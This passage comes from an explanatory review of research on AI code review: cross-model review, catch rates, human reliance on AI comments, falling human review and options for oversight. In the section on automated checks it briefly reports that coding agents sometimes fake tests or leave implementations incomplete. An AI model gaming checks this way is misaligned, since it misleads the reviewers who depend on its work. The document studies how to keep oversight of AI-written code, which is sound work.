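| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% |

Starting a new session made little difference. Song had earlier reported a benefit, but it shrank to a statistically insignificant gap after he excluded one same-session run whose records might not have been genuine model output. Of the three outside models, only GPT-5.4, which Song ranked as the most capable, caught clearly more errors than Claude.

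Song also compared pairs of reviews, running each Claude review in a new session. The first Claude review missed 94 of the 150 errors. A second Claude review caught eight of these, bringing the total caught to 64 (43 per cent), while GPT-5.4 caught 29, bringing it to 85 (57 per cent). The published counts give a correlation of about 0.3 between Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses, lower than for the nurses or radiologists.

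On the 29 items with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair caught 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed pair's gain may therefore come mostly from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, rather than from using two different models.

GPT-5.4 had no clear advantage when it saw only the code. When it also saw the original request, it caught 40 per cent of the errors, compared with 37 per cent for a new Claude session that did not see the request, but more of its reports matched no planted error. The experiment scored catches by automatically matching line numbers and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Because the errors were planted, the experiment is also a weak test of the main reason for choosing a different model, which is that an author may be blind to mistakes it made naturally.

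*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used naturally occurring mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems of medium or high difficulty, then reviewed both sets of solutions. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, could not run code, and had to return a final program.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
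|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 gained 21 correct programs when Claude reviewed its work, but it broke four times as many of Claude's programs as it fixed, so a difference between models doesn't by itself make review useful. GPT-5.5 also gained 15 correct programs by reviewing its own work. The other six of the 21 could come from Claude's different training or its greater ability, and the design can't separate the two. Claude working alone solved 106 problems, two more than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost.

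Some of the damage came from requiring the reviewer to return a program. A reviewer working this way can easily replace a working solution with a faulty one of its own, as GPT-5.5 did when it rewrote a correct solution around a different data structure. A reviewer that only comments leaves someone else to decide whether to change the code. Xiang and colleagues propose asking the reviewer to decide first whether to change anything.

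Both studies suggest that a reviewer's ability matters more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code. To settle the question, an experiment would need two equally able models from different companies, each reviewing mistakes that arose naturally in its own code and in the other's.

### How much do AI reviewers catch?

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI reviewers on 174 real pull requests, each linked to a defect discovered later. The best systems found about a third of these defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 per cent, although 78 per cent of its comments were useful in some way, so the share of useful comments is a poor guide to how well a reviewer catches defects.

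The projects had accepted all of these changes, so a reviewer that finds a third of the defects could add something to the existing checks. But the researchers used a model to remove defects it judged impossible to detect from the code, which makes the test easier. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.2, is about a year old, and current models may do better. When a model criticised and revised its own review, the catch rate rose by about 3 to 13 percentage points, so a second look by the same model can help, even though Song's repeated reviews did not.

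More recent models still accept a lot of faulty code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All the changes passed the original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before answering.

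| Wrong changes accepted (cost per review) | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% ($0.044) | 47% ($0.095) | 45% ($0.120) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% ($0.023) | 60% ($0.027) | 49% ($0.047) |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% ($0.002) | 64% ($0.004) | 51% ($0.008) |

Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct changes at every setting. Haiku, the smallest model, rejected between two and seven. At high effort, though, Haiku caught nearly as many wrong changes as Opus did at medium effort, for about 8 per cent of the price. If a sixth of incoming changes are wrong, review by Opus at high effort would raise the share of accepted changes that are correct from 83 to 91 per cent.

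These acceptance rates may overstate the reviewers' errors. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so accepting them could have been right. Without those 32, the advantage of high effort over low is no longer clear for any of the models. Opus also seemed to have memorised many of Django's official fixes. Reviews that relied on this memory accepted 71 per cent of the wrong changes, compared with 46 per cent for other reviews, though the memorised cases may also have been harder.

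Cuadron and Gupta (2026) report much worse results in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed programs written by all ten, including their own. Each wrong program was matched with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could run tests but were right only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Seven models were lenient and accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones.

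These programs were harder to judge partly because the agents that wrote them had already tested them and reported them finished. The agents' most common mistake was to break an existing feature that the request did not mention, and a reviewer who compares the code with the request has little reason to look there. Outside information did help. When a hidden set of tests found a fault and the agent received one message saying that verification had failed, the share of 20-step projects it completed rose from 51 to 59 per cent on average.

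More reviews catch more faults, but with diminishing returns. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had an OpenAI model repeatedly read programs written by a small Claude model. One reading flagged 10.7 per cent of the faulty programs, and eight readings together flagged 30.0 per cent. Eight independent readings would have flagged about 60 per cent. The eight readings also flagged 16.0 per cent of the correct programs. Twenty readings by models from three families flagged 48.2 per cent of the faulty programs and 36.0 per cent of the correct ones.

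Dong also examined the 57 faulty programs that none of these readings had flagged. For 44 of them, two AI raters agreed that the written specification didn't settle what the hidden tests required. This is weak evidence, because one of the raters was the agent that ran the study. But Ron and colleagues also traced some shared failures to an ambiguous specification. Adding more models that read the same unclear text can't establish what the customer meant, so someone has to ask the customer.

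### What AI comments do to the human reviewer

A person could fill that gap, provided the AI's comments don't narrow what the person looks at. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), with 29 developers who completed 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems. The developers did some reviews without help, started others from a review by GPT-4, and started the rest from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as automatic.

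Developers kept 89 per cent of the problems GPT-4 had reported. Their final reviews were longer, but the additional problems were mostly minor. The median reviewer reported half of the planted problems with or without GPT-4's help. GPT-4's reviews alone contained 42 per cent of the planted problems on average. If the developers had searched as well as they did unaided, and independently of GPT-4, the combined reviews should have contained about 70 per cent.

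When developers started from GPT-4's review, they reported about five problems of their own on average, compared with almost eight when they worked alone. As a group, they also commented on fewer different lines, 371 compared with 484. They therefore looked beyond the places the AI had pointed to, but found less there. The researchers inferred where developers looked from the location of their comments, since they did not track eye movements.

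Even the complete list saved developers no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own, as in blind double reading of mammograms.

The AI's comments can still be useful at that point, because people and models find different issues. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo with human reviewers on real pull requests. GPT-4 Turbo made about 2.4 times as many suggestions, but they covered only 10 per cent of the issues that people had raised. About 40 per cent of its other suggestions were meaningful, so a person would have to read five, on average, to find two worth considering. Both experiments used models that are now old, and a more accurate AI reviewer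 might save people time or make them search even less.

### When the AI trusts its tools

An AI reviewer can over-rely on automation. Many review systems give the model a report from a program that analyses code by fixed rules, and that report can be wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models pairs of C or C++ functions, one with a security flaw and the other with the flaw repaired, along with notes in the style of an analysis tool. Some of the notes were false. A false assurance said that a missing safety check was present, and could cite a line without the check. A false alarm said that an existing check was missing or did not work.

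False assurances did more damage than false alarms. One DeepSeek model found 75 per cent of the flaws with true notes and 64 per cent with false assurances about the same lines. False assurances also lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of seven models tested later. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and they raised it for some models because the models looked at the line in question and found the check. Pilots in the engine-fire experiment, however, acted on the false alarm.

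An assurance gives a reviewer no particular reason to check the code, and a silent warning system misleads a crew in the same way. Telling the reviewer in the prompt to treat the notes as unproven did not reliably help. Results were better when the model first checked each note against the code in a separate call and the reviewer then saw which notes had failed. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points without reducing it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

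The experiment covered only notes from an analysis tool, but pull request descriptions often contain similar assurances, such as "all input is validated". A reviewing model given the description with the code may accept them just as readily. A team could therefore withhold the description until the model has given its verdict, or have the model check each statement in it separately.

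## What happens to review when AI writes most of the code?

Review depends on how much code there is to check as well as on who checks it. In October 2026, Anthropic, which sells Claude, stated in its filing for a stock market listing that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the same filing that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution or give the share of this code that went into use without human editing.

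Growth was slower at Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines of code per change rose by 105.9 per cent in a year and changes per developer by 51 per cent, which together imply about three times as many lines per developer. Coding agents accounted for over 80 per cent of the extra changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

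### One company's review records

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mostly at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, followed a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer by using AI. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By April 2026, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

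| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total tripled, these shares imply that the number of changes with no human review rose about ninefold. The number that a person commented on still rose by about two-thirds, so reviewers were doing more.

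He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review, and took about 20 per cent longer to merge once the review had begun. The fall in human review therefore did not come from reviewers ignoring AI-written code in particular. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI reviewers approve some changes automatically.

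The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but developers only undo the faults they notice. A password in a log file, like the one Braz and colleagues planted, could stay there for years.

### Review in public projects

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these, 84 per cent had no recorded human review. About 61 per cent had no recorded review at all, and 23 per cent had only AI reviewers.

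The counts in the paper's table add up, but the text gives the share of reviewed pull requests that both people and AI reviewed as 40.34 per cent, when 4,034 out of 12,975 is 31.09 per cent. The count was probably copied as a percentage. The error doesn't affect the 84 per cent figure.

That figure may include code that people reviewed, because Duma and colleagues counted any pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had read and approved it. At the company He and colleagues studied, silent approvals were more common than reviews with a comment even before the AI push, so counting comments there would have missed most of the human review. A developer may also read an agent's code before submitting it, which leaves no trace in the pull request.

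Low participation in review is not specific to AI-written code. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 per cent of the humans'. But about a quarter of human comments on the agents' changes were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2 per cent on changes by people.

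Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied only merged changes. The share of agents' changes that no human reviewed fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 towards 14 per cent by early 2026, about the same as for people's changes. However, for 40.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. A developer who gave the agent its instructions is badly placed to notice mistakes in them.

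Other studies suggest that people look less closely at each change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests each over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second, and they wrote fewer comments. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. The agents received updates during those months, so approving more of their work may have been right.

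Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted human comments per 1,000 lines in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. The rate would halve if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on changes twice as long, so the fall shows that each line got less attention, but not that reviewers had become careless.

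### What reviewers say they understand

For its 2026 survey, LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe about reviewing AI-written code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey and benefits if companies believe human reviewers can't keep up. Kerner (2026) reports in VentureBeat that 45 per cent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25 per cent since they adopted AI tools.

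Eighty-two per cent of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58 per cent said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and another 11 per cent said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. These answers don't obviously serve the sponsor's interests, and they are consistent with the silent approvals in He and colleagues' data.

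Respondents also said that 47 per cent of their organisations relied on agents to review code the same agents had written. Nearly three-quarters said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This check protects against false alarms, but a person who checks only the flagged lines will miss whatever the AI misses, which is an omission error.

### How much can one reviewer read?

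The share of the code that a reviewer can read carefully, up to a maximum of 100 per cent, is

share read = (review hours × lines per hour) ÷ (changes × lines per change)

At He and colleagues' company, the average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. If each developer reviews as many pull requests as they submit, over 21 working days a month, and the average pull request is five times the median size, each developer's daily reading grows from about 175 lines to about 640. This estimate uses an average well above the median because a few very large pull requests usually contain many of the lines.

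Reading speed matters as much as volume. Fagan suggested inspecting operating-system code at 150 lines an hour, and teams inspected business programs at least four times as fast, which would be at least 600 lines an hour. The last row of the table assumes that Anthropic's 45-fold growth applies to an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day.

| Lines to review per day | Share read in one hour, at 150 lines an hour | At 600 lines an hour |
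|---|---|---|
| 175 (early 2025) | 85% | 100% |
| 640 (April 2026) | 23% | 93% |
| 4,500 (45 times 100) | 3% | 13% |

So the growth at He and colleagues' company would overwhelm a careful reviewer if the code is dense, but not necessarily if it is ordinary business code. No plausible reading speed is enough for 4,500 lines a day. A second hour of review would raise the last figure to 27 per cent, and Fagan found that people catch fewer errors after about two hours. A company at that volume has to slow down, let its reviewers skim or choose which code they read.

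### Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, customers could not check out or see prices on Amazon's website and app. Amazon blamed a software deployment. The Financial Times then reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had called staff to a meeting about recent failures. According to the article, Treadwell told junior and mid-level engineers in a briefing note to have more senior engineers sign off any AI-assisted change.

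Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, reports both the newspaper's account and Amazon's denial. Amazon said that it did not require such sign-offs and that the meeting was a regular weekly one. It also said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for the meeting. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but this was removed before the meeting.

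The two accounts of the cause may be partly compatible, since an engineer who acts on an AI's advice has arguably made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. They contradict each other on the sign-off rule, and the public evidence does not show which is right. If Amazon's version is correct, a person made a commission error in the one AI-related incident, and a rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied to it.

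Amazon does use human review as a remedy. After a separate incident in its cloud division, which it blamed on misconfigured access rights, the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This rule is much narrower than requiring sign-off on every AI-assisted change, which would have sent the work of many fast-moving engineers to a few senior ones.

### Checks that run without a reader

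Some checks need human attention when a team sets them up, but little each time they run. An automated test checks the thousandth change as thoroughly as the first. But it only covers cases that someone thought of, and if the agent wrote both the code and the test, the same misunderstanding may affect both.

Agents also sometimes cheat. Bodkin and colleagues list faked tests and incomplete implementations among the misbehaviour that careless reviewers could miss. A team can make cheating harder by keeping some tests where the agent can't read or edit them.

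Staged release limits the damage from faults that tests miss. The release system can restore the old version automatically if the new one has a higher error rate. This works well for crashes, but rare faults are hard to detect. Suppose a website handles a million requests a day and a fault breaks one request in 10,000. A trial with 2 per cent of the traffic would produce about two failures in a day, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary errors. Restoring the old version also doesn't bring back deleted data or undo a password leak.

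A machine-checked proof can cover every input instead of a sample. Someone writes a precise statement of what the program must do, for example that it never saves an order quantity outside the range 1 to 100. A person or an AI then writes a proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Nobody has to trust the proof's author, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

A proof shows only that the program meets its stated requirement. If a sorting program is required only to put its output in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. Someone therefore has to read the requirement carefully and check that the agent hasn't weakened it or added a convenient assumption. The proof may also rest on a simplified model of the computer. A proof that ignored rounding could have missed the error in the programs that wrongly compared cosines in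 Knight and Leveson's experiment. Many requirements, such as that customers will understand a form, are hard to state precisely enough to prove.

### Should a person have to read every change?

Many open-source projects insist on human involvement. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 118 policies on AI use among the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of these policies, 74 per cent required human involvement and 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions. The best argument for requiring human involvement is that people need to understand the code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written code without understanding it is meaningless, and that nobody has shown AI review to be an adequate substitute. Someone also has to know how a system works to repair it when it fails.

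If a rule only requires someone to review each change, a reviewer can satisfy it just by clicking a button. Bodkin and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with AI companies, propose testing directly whether people understand the work. Independent auditors would choose some pieces of work and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without AI help. If they couldn't explain the work, the company would have to pause it and any release that depended on it. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, the same chance would require 90 audits.

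No AI company has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues expect that the prospect of an audit will make people check more, but making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in a study by Mosier and colleagues. An audit with real consequences for a release might work better than an experimenter's instruction.

A second position is that people should read only the riskiest changes. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules or database structure should go to an engineer who owns that part of the program, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes go out without human review. Aviation similarly requires more independent checks for software whose failure would be more dangerous.

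Meta releases some code changes without human review. A model scores each change for the risk that it will cause an incident. Most bot-written changes can skip human review only if fixed rules, this score and an AI reviewer all allow it. Changes that people submit face stricter limits, and by default only the safest 5 per cent qualify. Adams and colleagues report that the system has released more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But Meta had chosen these changes because they looked safe, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents under any kind of review. Adams and colleagues also claim that the system cut the median time to close a change by over 330 per cent, which is impossible, since a time can't fall by more than 100 per cent.

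The weak point is the risk score, which can miss dangerous changes. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents, which would leave the other 40 per cent among the changes that looked safe. The people sorting changes can also misjudge which ones matter, as happened with Boeing's change to MCAS, which gave the software more power at low speed. In the LeadDev survey, 68 per cent said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

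The third position is to replace most reading with evidence about the code. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Meta, argues that line-by-line review cannot work for AI-generated code at this scale. The system it describes infers what the developer wanted, measures how far the agent's code departs from it, and picks out the parts that most need attention. If these signals look good, the developer can confirm that the change is correct and release it without waiting for a colleague.

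Maddila and colleagues report no defects attributed to such changes, but developers reverted 0.33 per cent of them, compared with 0.17 per cent of standard changes. In tests on changes with known problems, the tool that picks out risky code flagged nothing in about 42 per cent of them and found only about a tenth of the problems that human reviewers had pointed out. An author who releases a change because the tool shows no warnings may therefore be releasing problems it missed.

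Where there are too many changes to read them all, reviewing by risk looks like the most workable of these positions, provided that the company also checks the changes it has classed as safe. It could have a careful reader review a random sample of them. If the reader found no serious fault in 300 changes, the true rate of serious faults would probably be below 1 per cent, or below 2 per cent if the reader catches only half of them. A company that releases thousands of changes a day might still find 2 per cent too high, but it would have a rough estimate of the risk.
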